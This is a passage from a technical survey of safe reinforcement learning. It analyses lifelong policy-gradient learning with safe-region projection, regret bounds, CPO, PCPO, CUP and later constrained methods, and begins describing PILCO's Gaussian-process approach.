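In each round, the learner meets a task, collects a batch of trajectories and updates L and S in two stages.

The first stage ignores the constraints. For common policies, the objective is convex in L and in S separately, but not in both together. The learner therefore alternates between improving L with S fixed and improving S with L fixed. It can use ordinary or natural gradients, and if the policy is Gaussian, each half of the problem also has an exact solution.

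The second stage projects the result, L̃ and S̃, back onto the feasible set. "Closest" here means the smallest Bregman divergence. For a convex function ψ, *Dynamical Models and Tracking Regret in Online Convex Programming* (2013) defines this as

D(x‖y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ∇ψ(y)ᵀ(x − y),

which is the height of ψ at x above the tangent drawn at y. If ψ(x) = x², the divergence is (x − y)². If ψ(x) = ½xᵀGx, it is the distance that Thomas and colleagues used in their projection. A different choice of ψ gives the KL divergence.

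Bou Ammar and colleagues first take ψ to be the whole accumulated objective. This is expensive, because it includes every past round, so they replace the losses with linear approximations. A linear function is its own tangent and adds nothing to the divergence. Only the last two terms of the objective remain, and the projection minimises

μ₂‖L − L̃‖² + μ₁‖S − S̃‖².

So the Bregman projection is a Euclidean projection with two weights, even when the first stage used natural gradients. Thomas and colleagues had warned against combining Euclidean projection with natural gradients for single steps.

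The constraints contain the product of L and sₜ, which makes the projection hard to solve in one go. The algorithm alternates between two standard kinds of convex program:

1. With S fixed, a semidefinite program finds L. Its unknown is the matrix X = LᵀL, whose eigenvalues must lie between p and q. The program also fixes the length of each task's parameter vector through sₜᵀX sₜ.
2. With L fixed, a second-order cone program finds S. This kind of program allows linear constraints and limits on the lengths of vectors. It requires Aₜ L sₜ = bₜ − cₜ, where the slack cₜ cannot be negative or longer than a set maximum.

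The first program is a relaxation because X fixes lengths but not directions. For the light cart, the gains (6, 1) and (1, 6) have the same length, but their sums are 8 and 13, so only the first pair is safe. The second program must therefore enforce the safety constraints, which it can do only if it has a solution for the L it receives. If setting all gains to zero is safe and the slack limit is large enough, setting sₜ to zero always gives a solution. The paper gives no guarantee for other cases.

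The printed projection problem also contains two mistakes. It swaps p and q, and it puts a plus sign in front of the terms that should pull the solution towards L̃ and S̃, although expanding the squared distances gives a minus sign. With the plus sign, the semidefinite program would return the smallest L that the constraints allow, regardless of what the first stage had learned. Correcting the sign would make L match L̃ in overall size, though still not in direction.

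### What √R means

Write zⱼ for the L and S that the learner holds in round j. Its regret after R rounds is

Σⱼ ℓⱼ(zⱼ) − minᵤ Σⱼ ℓⱼ(u),

where u is any fixed feasible choice of L and S. The comparison is fairly demanding, since u can still contain a different policy for each task. Theorem 1 states that, with η = 1/√R, the regret is at most a constant times √R.

If the constant is 1, total regret is at most 12.2 after 150 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.082 to 0.01. Halving that bound takes four times as many rounds. According to Bou Ammar and colleagues, the regret of earlier lifelong learners grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so their average would not shrink.

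The size of the constant also matters. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, regret over R rounds can never exceed R, so with a constant of 100 the theorem gives no tighter bound until after round 10,000.

The proof has three steps:

1. *The gradients are bounded.* The policy is assumed to be Gaussian, with bounded actions and state features. The gradient of its loss can then be large only if the policy parameters are large. After projection, Aₜαₜ = bₜ − cₜ with bounded slack, which limits the size of αₜ. The safety constraints thus help to prove the regret bound.
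2. *L and S are bounded.* The limit q bounds L directly. The coefficients in S are bounded because αₜ is bounded and p keeps L from becoming too small.
3. *A standard inequality from online learning combines the two.* For any fixed feasible u, regret is at most η Σⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + (Ω(u) − Ω(z₁))/η, where gⱼ is the vector that defines the linearised loss and Ω(z) = μ₁‖S‖² + μ₂‖L‖². If every ‖gⱼ‖ is at most G and the difference in Ω is at most D, the bound is ηRG² + D/η. Setting η = 1/√R turns this into (G² + D)√R.

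A large η makes the first term large because the learner overreacts to each round, while a small η makes the second term large because the learner moves too slowly from its starting point.

### What the theorem leaves out

A regret bound alone would permit accidents. A learner that crashed in 100 of 10,000 rounds, incurring a regret of 1 each time and none otherwise, would still meet a bound of √R. Only the projection rules out such crashes, and it does so only if the supplied regions are correct.

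The loss is also not the expected cost of running the policy. Bou Ammar and colleagues start from expected cost, take its logarithm and apply Jensen's inequality. This leaves

ℓⱼ(α) = −(1/n) Σ log π_α(action | state),

summed over all the steps of the n sampled trajectories, plus a constant. The costs of the trajectories have ended up in the constant. As written, then, the loss is low when the policy would probably repeat the sampled actions, whether they were good or bad. If exploration noise pushed the cart into the wall, imitating that push would lower the loss. Ordinary policy gradients avoid this by weighting each log-probability by how well the episode went. The experiments used a standard natural actor–critic, which presumably did the same, so the learner they tested was probably better than the one in the theorem.

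The alternative u is also evaluated on trajectories that the learner collected, not on those that u would have produced. The proof uses results from *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013), which does treat the decision process itself and lets an adversary change both its losses and its transition probabilities. The regret in that paper also grows as the square root of the number of rounds, but the analysis requires finite sets of states and actions and a condition on how quickly the process mixes.

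Linearising the losses causes a further problem because they are not convex in L and S together. With a convex loss, the linear version never understates regret, but here it can. Suppose L and s are single numbers, the observed action is 1, and the loss is (1 − Ls)². A learner at L = 1, s = 0 has loss 1, while L = 3, s = 1/3 has loss 0. The real gap is 1, but the tangent at the learner's position gives only 2/3. Bou Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that one linear approximation would be too restrictive, so they move the point of approximation every round. This improves the approximation, but it can still understate regret.

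The feasible set isn't convex either. With the constraint Ls ≤ 1, both (L, s) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) are allowed, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives a product of 1.56. In its general form, which *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) takes from the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the inequality in step 3 requires a closed convex set. The 2015 proof applies its version to a set that isn't convex, and the alternating programs aren't guaranteed to find the closest point in that set. This looks like a gap in the proof. The √R rate is well supported for an idealised learner with linear losses, a convex feasible set and exact projection, but not for the algorithm that Bou Ammar and colleagues ran.

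Finally, the constant in the bound grows with the number of tasks, because the last line of the proof has a term proportional to √R times that number. With ten recurring tasks, this is only a factor of ten. But if every round brought a new task, the bound would grow as R√R, and average regret could increase indefinitely. The theorem therefore suits a fixed pool of recurring tasks better than a series of new ones.

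### Ten versions of three machines

Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a mass with a spring and damper, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor. They made ten tasks for each system by varying physical properties such as mass, length or inertia. Training took from 150 rounds for the mass to 10,000 for the quadrotor, with 50 trajectories of 150 steps in each round. The quadrotor therefore needed 500,000 simulated flights, far too many for a real machine.

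Without safety constraints, the new learner started with better policies and improved faster than either PG-ELLA or a natural actor–critic that learned each task separately, even though the actor–critic received 50 extra trajectories per iteration. Results were similar for values of p and q between 0.1 and 10. This is good evidence that the shared basis helps, but the comparisons did not measure how much the safety constraints reduce performance.

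In the tests with constraints, the new learner needed one observation of a quadrotor task to reach safe parameters, while the separate learner needed 545 and PG-ELLA needed 510. The difference is unsurprising, since only the new learner was given the safe region. The other two reached it only when reducing cost happened to move their parameters into it.

One observation also consisted of 50 trajectories, so the quadrotor flew 50 times before the first projection. Its initial policies came from a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a model, and this probably made those first flights less dangerous. Because the constraints were known in advance, the learner could have projected its parameters before the first flight.

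The constrained tests on the mass and the cart-pole gave the learner the same task in every round, and the quadrotor tests followed a similar procedure. They therefore did not examine the danger particular to lifelong learning, that practice on one machine makes another unsafe. They also did not measure regret or check whether policies inside the regions behaved safely.

### Regret measured in real reward and cost

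Later theory mostly replaces known parameter regions with limits on expected cost. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats each arriving task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Within a task, the learner follows the natural gradient of reward while the cost limits hold, and reduces cost when a limit is broken. Between tasks, a second learner adjusts the initial policy and the learning rate to improve learning on the next task, an approach called meta-learning.

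They bound two averages over tasks, the shortfall in reward and the excess over the cost limit. In the simplest version, after N tasks with M learning steps each, both are at most a constant times

(1/√M) · √(log N / N + D²),

where D² measures how far the tasks' best policies are, on average, from the best single starting policy. If the tasks are identical, D is zero and more tasks keep helping. With D² = 0.25, the other term is already down to 0.046 after 100 tasks, so further tasks hardly matter and only more practice within each one reduces the bound. This version assumes that the learner finds out the optimal policy after each task. The practical version uses estimates and adds a term for their errors.

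These bounds concern actual reward and cost, which is a clear advance on the 2015 theorem, but their safety guarantee is weaker. The learner can exceed a limit during training, and because the average counts costs below the limit as negative, a task with costs far below its limit can offset a dangerous one.

### Safety at every step of adaptation

Stronger guarantees were available for single tasks. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that a learner that already knows a strictly safe policy can, with arbitrarily high probability, avoid all violations of an expected-cost limit. The learner's regret still grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) proved a similar regret rate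 while keeping the state itself in a safe region with high probability, but only for a one-dimensional linear system.

For learners that adapt to new tasks, *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, derives an exact formula for a policy update that satisfies the constraints at every step. On simulated locomotion and navigation tasks, training was up to 70% faster than with earlier methods. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that its safety guarantee assumes the new task is known. Their own method drops that assumption, but needs a simulator where violations do no harm:

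1. In simulation, the learner samples tasks until almost any new task will be close to one it has seen. It stores a nearly optimal policy for each, plus one cautious policy that is safe for all of them.
2. On the real task, it starts with the cautious policy and picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as a candidate.
3. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the two. It raises the candidate's share as evidence accumulates, and discards the candidate if average reward or cost differs too much from the prediction.

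With high probability, every mixture meets the limit on expected cost. After K episodes, regret is at most of order √(CK) plus a term proportional to εK, where C is the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution to within a distance ε. Because of the second term, average regret does not vanish unless ε also shrinks. A matching lower bound on the number of samples shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better on the hardest cases.

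C can be very large. If five physical properties vary evenly over a range, halving ε multiplies C by 32. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that prior training offers little benefit in that case. Their experiment used a seven-by-seven grid.

A mixture can also meet the cost limit on average while containing an unsafe policy. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the cautious policy has an average cost of 0.1 and the candidate has an average cost of 2.1. Using the candidate in one episode out of ten gives an average of exactly 0.3, so the mixture is feasible, but in those episodes the cart runs a policy whose average cost is seven times the limit.

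*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) instead learns the probability of avoiding unsafe states indefinitely, given the physical state and the learner's current belief about which task it faces. A cart of unknown mass near a wall could then brake early until it has learned how heavy it is, which is much closer to the behavior needed there.

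### Remembering earlier constraints

A lifelong learner must also stay safe when an old task returns. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) describes an early safe lifelong policy-gradient method, evidently the 2015 one, as ignoring catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones. This is a little harsh, because the 2015 learner keeps the losses from every past round in its objective and still enforces the constraints of every task it has seen. However, its experiments did not test whether this worked.

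*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in neural-network policies. In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had a speed limit and lost or regained a leg every million steps. Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam and colleagues) reduced total cost to about 500, from about 7,400 for an unconstrained learner. But when a task returned, the constrained learner had lost 59% of the reward it had gained on that task, compared with 24% for the unconstrained learner. Safe EWC subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and uses Fisher information to protect weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It did better on both measures, with a total cost of about 390 and a loss of 18%.

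The result did not hold for a robot arm that had to work around a coffee mug without tipping it. Safe EWC completed only 14% of its tasks, while Constrained Policy Optimization completed 85% but again forgot more than half of what it had learned. Safety and memory don't always conflict, though. On a four-legged robot, a method that adjusts its cost penalty during training kept costs low and forgot almost nothing.

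The 2015 learner stores its constraints as explicit inequalities instead of in the weights of a network, so later training cannot erase them.

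## Projecting onto a cost limit estimated from experience

In the methods described so far, someone supplies the safe region. That works for the cart's motor limit, but not for a limit on the time the cart may spend against the wall. The gains that meet that limit depend on the cart's mass, the friction and the bumps it meets, and the learner knows none of these. Achiam and colleagues object to the 2015 lifelong method partly because it requires constraints that are linear in the policy parameters. They also say that solving its semidefinite program takes too much computation for deep networks.

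Alternatively, the learner can estimate the safe region from experience. It runs its current policy, records costs as well as rewards, and estimates which nearby policies would keep the expected cost within the limit h, so it never needs to estimate the whole region. Because the learner projects onto an estimate, the projected policy can still be unsafe.

### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

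The learner has to predict the cost of a new policy π′ from data that the old policy π collected. Let J_C(π) be a policy's expected cumulative cost. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra cost to expect after taking action a in state s, compared with choosing an action as π usually does. For small changes of policy,

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

where the states come from runs of π and the actions from π′. The approximation ignores the fact that π′ will visit different states. If the cart's new policy pushes harder, for instance, it may reach the wall at speeds that never occurred under the old one.

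Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost exceeds this prediction by at most

2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · D,

where D is the average total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. To get ε_C, take the expected cost advantage of π′ in each state and find the largest absolute value. Both ε_C and D are zero if the policy does not change.

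### Constrained Policy Optimization

The 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets both the predicted cost limit and a trust region. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, g and a the gradients of predicted reward and cost, F the Fisher matrix, and b = J_C − h the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. For small steps the problem becomes

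maximise gᵀΔ, subject to aᵀΔ + b ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ.

The solution has the form Δ = F⁻¹(g − νa)/λ. The number ν acts as a penalty on cost, and CPO recalculates it at every update, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust their penalty gradually. Finding λ and ν is easy when there are few constraints, and there is an exact formula when there is only one. Inverting F for a neural network would be impractical, so CPO approximates F⁻¹g and F⁻¹a with the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying vectors by F. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.

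Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region meets it. CPO then ignores reward for one update and takes the longest permitted step that reduces cost:

Δ = −√(2δ/(aᵀF⁻¹a)) · F⁻¹a.

Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This penalizes the learner for approaching an unsafe state as well as for being in one, and in their tests it almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

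Those tests used a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In the circle task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In the gather task, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot the limit. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on the penalty's weight. In the circle task, the four-legged robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

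### Reward first, then projection

Yang and colleagues split CPO's joint problem into two in 2020. Their method, Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), repeats three stages:

1. Run the current policy θₖ and estimate g, a, F and b from the recorded episodes.
2. Take the best step for reward inside the trust region, ignoring cost. This is a natural gradient step of fixed KL length, Δ₁ = √(2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g.
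3. Project the result onto the half-space where the predicted cost is at most h.

Together these stages give a closed formula:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + Δ₁ − max(0, (aᵀΔ₁ + b)/(aᵀG⁻¹a)) · G⁻¹a.

As before, the matrix G defines "closest". Setting G = F gives the KL projection, while the identity gives projection by ordinary distance, which the paper calls L². The paper writes H for F and L for G. PCPO needs no line search or separate recovery rule.

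In an example with two policy parameters, F and G are both the identity, g = (1, 0), a = (1, 1), b = 0 and δ = 0.005. The policy is exactly at its cost limit, and increasing the first parameter raises both reward and cost.

The reward step has length √0.01 = 0.1, so it is (0.1, 0). It would raise the predicted cost by 0.1. Since aᵀa = 2, the projection subtracts 0.05 from each parameter, and the final step is (0.05, −0.05). This returns the predicted cost to the limit and keeps half of the predicted gain in reward.

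CPO would move in the same direction but go as far as the trust region allows, to (0.071, −0.071). It gets 41% more predicted reward than PCPO from the same δ. PCPO's shorter step leaves less room for error in the linear prediction of cost, which may be one reason it broke the limit less often in the experiments below.

The two methods differ more when the policy is already over the limit. With b = 0.2, no step of length 0.1 can bring the predicted cost down to the limit, so CPO takes its recovery step, (−0.071, −0.071). This removes 0.141 of the excess and leaves 0.059 for later updates. PCPO moves by (−0.05, −0.15), which removes the whole predicted excess and gives up less reward. But this step is 0.158 long, outside the trust region of 0.1, and the linear prediction is less reliable at that distance.

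The printed projection problem omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the predicted cost, although the proof includes it. This is presumably a misprint. The omission makes no difference when b is zero, but with γ = 0.995 it would make the correction for an existing excess 200 times too large.

### How far one update can exceed the limit

Theorem 3.1 covers a policy that currently meets the constraint, updated with the KL projection. It states that

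J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ h + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

and that expected reward falls by at most the same expression with ε_R, the corresponding quantity for reward, in place of ε_C. Achiam and colleagues had already proved the same cost bound for CPO, so the projection does not improve the worst case. The proof has three steps:

1. The reward step changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most δ. The old policy is in the feasible set, and projecting onto a convex set cannot take the new policy further from a point already in it. The projected policy is therefore still within δ of the old one.
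2. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance D is then at most √(δ/2).
3. The projection brings the predicted cost down to h or less. The true cost exceeds the prediction by at most 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · √(δ/2), which equals the last term of the theorem.

Yang and colleagues comment that the worst case is tolerable if δ is small. They used δ = 10⁻⁴ throughout, and whether this is small enough depends almost entirely on the discount factor:

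| Discount factor γ | Permitted excess over h |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 ε_C |
| 0.99 | 140 ε_C |
| 0.995 (robot experiments) | 563 ε_C |
| 0.999 (traffic experiments) | 14,100 ε_C |

In the simplest circle task, an episode lasts 50 steps and the limit is 5. If each step outside the safe zone costs 1, the cost can never exceed 50, so the theorem's bound is informative only if ε_C is below 0.08. A single state in which the new policy is a little more dangerous could push ε_C above that. To bring the factor of 563 down to 1.3, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and learning would hardly progress. Achiam and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the update their theory fully guarantees might take very small steps when γ is close to 1, so CPO uses a trust region instead.

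Theorem 3.2 covers a policy that currently violates the constraint. It replaces δ in both bounds with δ + b²/(2aᵀF⁻¹a), so the guarantee weakens as the violation grows. In the example with b = 0.2, this sum is 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015, and the KL divergence of PCPO's step was 0.0125.

The proof of the reward half of Theorem 3.2 has a gap. It reuses the argument for Theorem 3.1, which drops the predicted change in reward by assuming it is not negative. That assumption is reasonable when the old policy is feasible, but here the predicted change was −0.05. If γ were zero, the theorem would imply that returning to the cost limit never reduces reward, which is false whenever reward and cost rise together. The cost half of the theorem does not depend on this assumption.

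Both theorems also rest on three assumptions:

- *The constraint set is convex.* The predicted cost is linear in the action probabilities, so this holds if the learner can choose those probabilities freely. It generally fails for the weights of a neural network. Yang and colleagues argue that a linear approximation is accurate enough for small steps.
- *KL divergence is symmetric for small steps.* The proof swaps the order of the two policies. At δ = 10⁻⁴ this is harmless. If the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy changes by 1%, the divergence is about 10⁻⁴ in either direction, and the two values differ by only about 1%.
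- *The estimates are exact.* This is the most doubtful of the three. Policy A from earlier jams the cart against the wall for 50 steps in one episode out of a hundred, so its expected cost is 0.5. A learner that runs it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no accident and estimating the cost as zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 2,500 episodes.

### Robots and traffic lights

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the circle and gather tasks, each with a point mass and a four-legged robot, and on two traffic simulations. In one, the learner controlled the traffic lights of a road grid and had to avoid keeping any light red for more than seven seconds. In the other, it had to steer autonomous cars through a bottleneck without holding up human drivers for more than ten seconds. Yang and colleagues describe both constraints as matters of fairness. Each task had five runs.

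On average, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward, but its advantage varied widely between tasks. For the point mass, at equal reward, PCPO had 66 times fewer violations than CPO in the circle task and 15 times fewer in the gather task. The advantage was much smaller in traffic. PCPO still performed better when the researchers reduced the data for each update to 1%, although both reward and cost fluctuated more.

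The experiments left out the safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost and found to help CPO. The comparison therefore shows that PCPO's update did better than CPO's, but it may overstate PCPO's lead over the full 2017 method.

On the road grid, PCPO with the KL projection broke the constraint more often than a learner that ignored the constraint. Yang and colleagues traced this to the Fisher matrix. Some of its eigenvalues were far larger than others, and ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method were too few to calculate F⁻¹a accurately, so the projection pushed the policy in the wrong direction. With twenty iterations, the error shrank and the policy met the constraint better.

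### KL or ordinary distance

The L² projection avoids this problem because its correction points along the vector a and needs no inverse. In four of the six combinations of task and machine, all except those with the point mass, it led to fewer violations than the KL projection, even though the KL version is the one with a proven bound on cost. The KL projection improved reward more steadily.

Combining a natural gradient step with an L² projection is the mismatch that Thomas and colleagues warned about in 2013. Yang and colleagues confirm that the two versions stop at different points. In practice, the L² version ended with less reward for the point mass in the gather task but was ahead for the four-legged robot late in the circle task.

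The warning from 2013 assumed a known Fisher matrix. For a policy with thousands of parameters, the learner has to estimate the matrix, and if the estimate is bad, a mismatched projection can be safer than a matched one. Yang and colleagues suggested monitoring the matrix during training to choose the projection, but left this to future work.

### Projection without the Fisher matrix

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, make two criticisms of CPO and PCPO. Both replace the true objective and constraint with linear or quadratic approximations without bounding the resulting error, and both need expensive calculations with F⁻¹. Their method, CUP, keeps PCPO's two steps but carries them out by ordinary gradient descent. The first step maximises predicted reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy. The second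 finds the policy closest to the result that satisfies

predicted cost + β√KL ≤ h.

The term β√KL is a safety margin that grows with the size of the policy change. The second step, CUP's projection, contains a small Lagrangian problem, which the program solves approximately by alternating between adjusting the policy and adjusting a multiplier on the constraint.

CUP also bounds the cost after each update, but this bound is of little use for robots. It contains the factor γλ(|S| − 1) + 1, where |S| is the number of states and λ is a setting of the advantage estimator that trades noise against bias. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so the bound is infinite unless λ is zero, in which case it reduces to the kind of bound CPO already had.

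On five simulated robot tasks with ten runs each, CUP finished within the cost limit every time and earned more reward than any other method that did so. PCPO finished over the limit on four of the five tasks, on one of them by less than 2%. On the four-legged robot, its cost was 175 against a limit of 103.

### Getting back under the limit

Three later methods change what happens near or beyond the cost limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduces C-TRPO, which modifies the divergence that defines the trust region so that the region contains only safe policies and no projection is needed. The paper proves that a related natural-gradient method converges to the best safe policy, but any practical version must still estimate the cost.

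*SB-TRPO* (2025) addresses a cost limit of zero, which a learner may exceed for most of its training. During that time, CPO would use every update only to reduce cost. SB-TRPO instead requires each step to achieve at least a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and among the steps that do, it chooses the one that most improves reward. In the two-parameter example, the largest available reduction is 0.141. Setting β = 1, which recovers CPO, achieves all of it but lowers the predicted reward by 0.071. Setting β = 0.5 lowers the predicted cost by 0.071 and raises the predicted reward by 0.026. For the idealised update with any β between 0 and 1, the paper proves that cost converges to its minimum and reward to the best value possible at that cost.

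The third, by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, starts from a Lagrangian method, whose penalty reacts late. They reject projection as expensive and sensitive to approximation errors, and argue that CUP's projection does not preserve the optimum of the original problem. Their correction nonetheless comes from the same geometry. If the policy exceeds the limit by b and the cost gradient is a, the linearised boundary is b/‖a‖ away. With an excess of 0.2, that distance is 0.1 if the gradient has length 2, but 2 if it has length 0.1. CSPO adds a term to the objective whose gradient is

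α · (b/‖a‖²) · a,

which is a fraction α of PCPO's L² correction for an existing excess. The term vanishes when the policy is feasible, so the solutions of the original problem do not change.

Belouadah and colleagues compared it with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. On four of these tasks the results were as follows, with reward first and cost second:

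| Task | CSPO | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,729 / 18.5 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 4,706 / 14.7 | 5,451 / 15.9 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,113 / 22.5 | 1,597 / 23.2 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.8 / 27.1 | 19.3 / 24.8 |

PCPO kept to the limit on the three walking tasks but earned much less reward than CPO, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found in 2020. CUP, which had kept to every limit in its own paper, finished slightly over the limit on Ant and well over it on PointButton. C-TRPO exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, so its trust regions evidently contained some unsafe policies once it had to estimate costs. CSPO did best on all four navigation tasks, but on HalfCheetah it earned 2,008 to C-TRPO's 2,749 at almost the same cost.

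CSPO recovers more slowly where cost changes steeply, because it makes smaller corrections there to avoid overshooting. The humanoid took about six epochs to return to safety in such a region, compared with about two where the cost was flatter. CSPO also needs an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to estimate when accidents are rare.

### Allowing for errors in the estimate

None of these methods guarantees that a sampled estimate is good enough. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) derive an explicit number of episodes per update that is enough for a safe policy to stay safe after the update with a chosen probability. A user could then stop training at any time and have a safe policy. The drawback is the number of episodes required, and they demonstrated the method only on a navigation example. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety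 Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) extends the approach to learning from data that other policies collected. The update is again a kind of projection, since it follows the direction closest to the plain gradient among those that satisfy conditions derived from the constraints.

The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps confidence bounds on the costs and transition probabilities, and projects onto policies that meet the limit given those bounds. If no such policy exists, it runs a safe policy supplied in advance. Every policy it runs is therefore safe with high probability. Unlike CPO and PCPO, the algorithm needs a known safe policy from the start.

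A cautious learner can also miss out on reward by leaving part of its cost budget unused. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained reward breaks the limit, the best permitted policy uses the whole budget. If some budget were left, the learner could gain reward by mixing in a little of a higher-cost, higher-reward policy. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the learner can choose any policy.

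Their method therefore splits each update into two parts. The first is the reward gradient projected along the surface of constant cost, as in Rosen's method. The second moves the cost towards the limit, lowering it if the policy is over the limit and raising it if the policy is under. On the one navigation task they tested, the method earned more reward than two others, both of which settled well below the limit. But the theory assumes exact gradients and costs. With noisy estimates, a policy held at the limit will sometimes exceed it, so this approach gives up the margin that Achiam and colleagues deliberately added.

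### Several limits at once

A real machine usually has more than one limit. Yang and colleagues propose projecting onto each constraint in turn, but the result can depend on the order. In the first example, the reward step was (0.1, 0) and the cost constraint required the two changes to sum to at most zero. If a second constraint lets the first parameter rise by at most 0.02, projecting onto the cost constraint first gives (0.05, −0.05) and then (0.02, −0.05). The opposite order gives (0.02, 0) and then (0.01, −0.01). Both final steps satisfy both constraints, but the second has only half the predicted reward of the first.

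Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, criticise repeated projection for this dependence on order and for shrinking the reward step as constraints accumulate. They replace the natural gradients of the reward and the costs with perpendicular directions, constructed so that the order has no effect. The trust region becomes a ball in a space with at most one more dimension than there are constraints, and they handle all the limits together by solving a single small problem. If the policy exceeds some limits, they look for a direction that reduces every excess without breaking the limits the policy already meets.

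In simulation, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learned to walk under limits on balance, height and foot timing, starting from policies that broke several of them. LOCU and an earlier trust-region method both met all three limits, with rewards among the best. Their results differed when the two-legged robot also had to reach a goal under limits on speed, energy and contact with hazards. Body tilt and height were then about 30 times over their limits, and the earlier method's updates mostly targeted the wrong constraints. Standard solvers did much better with LOCU's perpendicular directions than with the original gradients. The comparison did not include PCPO, and Lim and Yoo note that their guarantees are local and do not ensure that training ends at the best feasible policy.

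## Testing a policy on a Gaussian-process model of the system before running it

Constrained Policy Optimization and most of its successors estimate how unsafe a policy is by running it. A cart that learns this way has to hit a wall before its risk estimates account for collisions.

A learner can instead build a model of the machine from the few episodes it has recorded and test new policies on it. The learner then runs a policy on the real machine only if the model predicts an acceptably low risk. A policy that takes the cart somewhere new is risky partly because the learner lacks data about what happens there, so the model has to quantify how uncertain its predictions are. Polymenakos and colleagues chose a Gaussian process (GP) for this reason. Their method, SafePen, adds a safety check to an older learner called PILCO.

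### PILCO

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, wanted to learn control tasks in a handful of trials. The main obstacle was model bias. If a learner fits a single model to a little data and treats it as correct, its predictions away from the data are essentially arbitrary, and it ends up optimising the policy for a machine that doesn't exist. PILCO instead uses a GP to average over all the models that could plausibly have produced the data. It works as follows:

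1. Apply random controls to the system and record what happens.
2. Fit a GP to all the data so far. The input is the state and control at one step, and the output is the change in state by the next.
3. Use the GP to predict a whole episode under the current policy parameters θ, calculate the expected cost, and follow its gradient until θ stops improving.
4. Run the resulting policy once on the real system, add the new data, and return to stage 2.

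Nearly all the trial and error happens in stage 3, inside the model. On a real cart with a pendulum attached, PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience. Every earlier method that used no expert knowledge had needed at least ten times as much. For a simulated unicycle, PILCO needed about 20 trials, or about 30 seconds of riding, and the final policy kept the unicycle upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

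The GP's uncertainty was essential to learning. When Deisenroth and Rasmussen repeated the pendulum task in simulation using only the GP's mean prediction, the learner failed. The first data contained no states near the upright position, so the learner used the model's initial assumption there as if it were certain.

PILCO was efficient but did not account for safety. The unicycle quickly fell over in each of the five random trials that supplied PILCO's first data.

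### Predicting an episode by moment matching

Stage 3 predicts the episode one step at a time. The exact distribution of the state soon has no simple form, so PILCO uses moment matching to keep it Gaussian throughout. If the state at step t − 1 has mean μₜ₋₁ and covariance Σₜ₋₁, each step goes as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the control that the policy would apply, along with its covariance with the state. For a linear policy this is exact.
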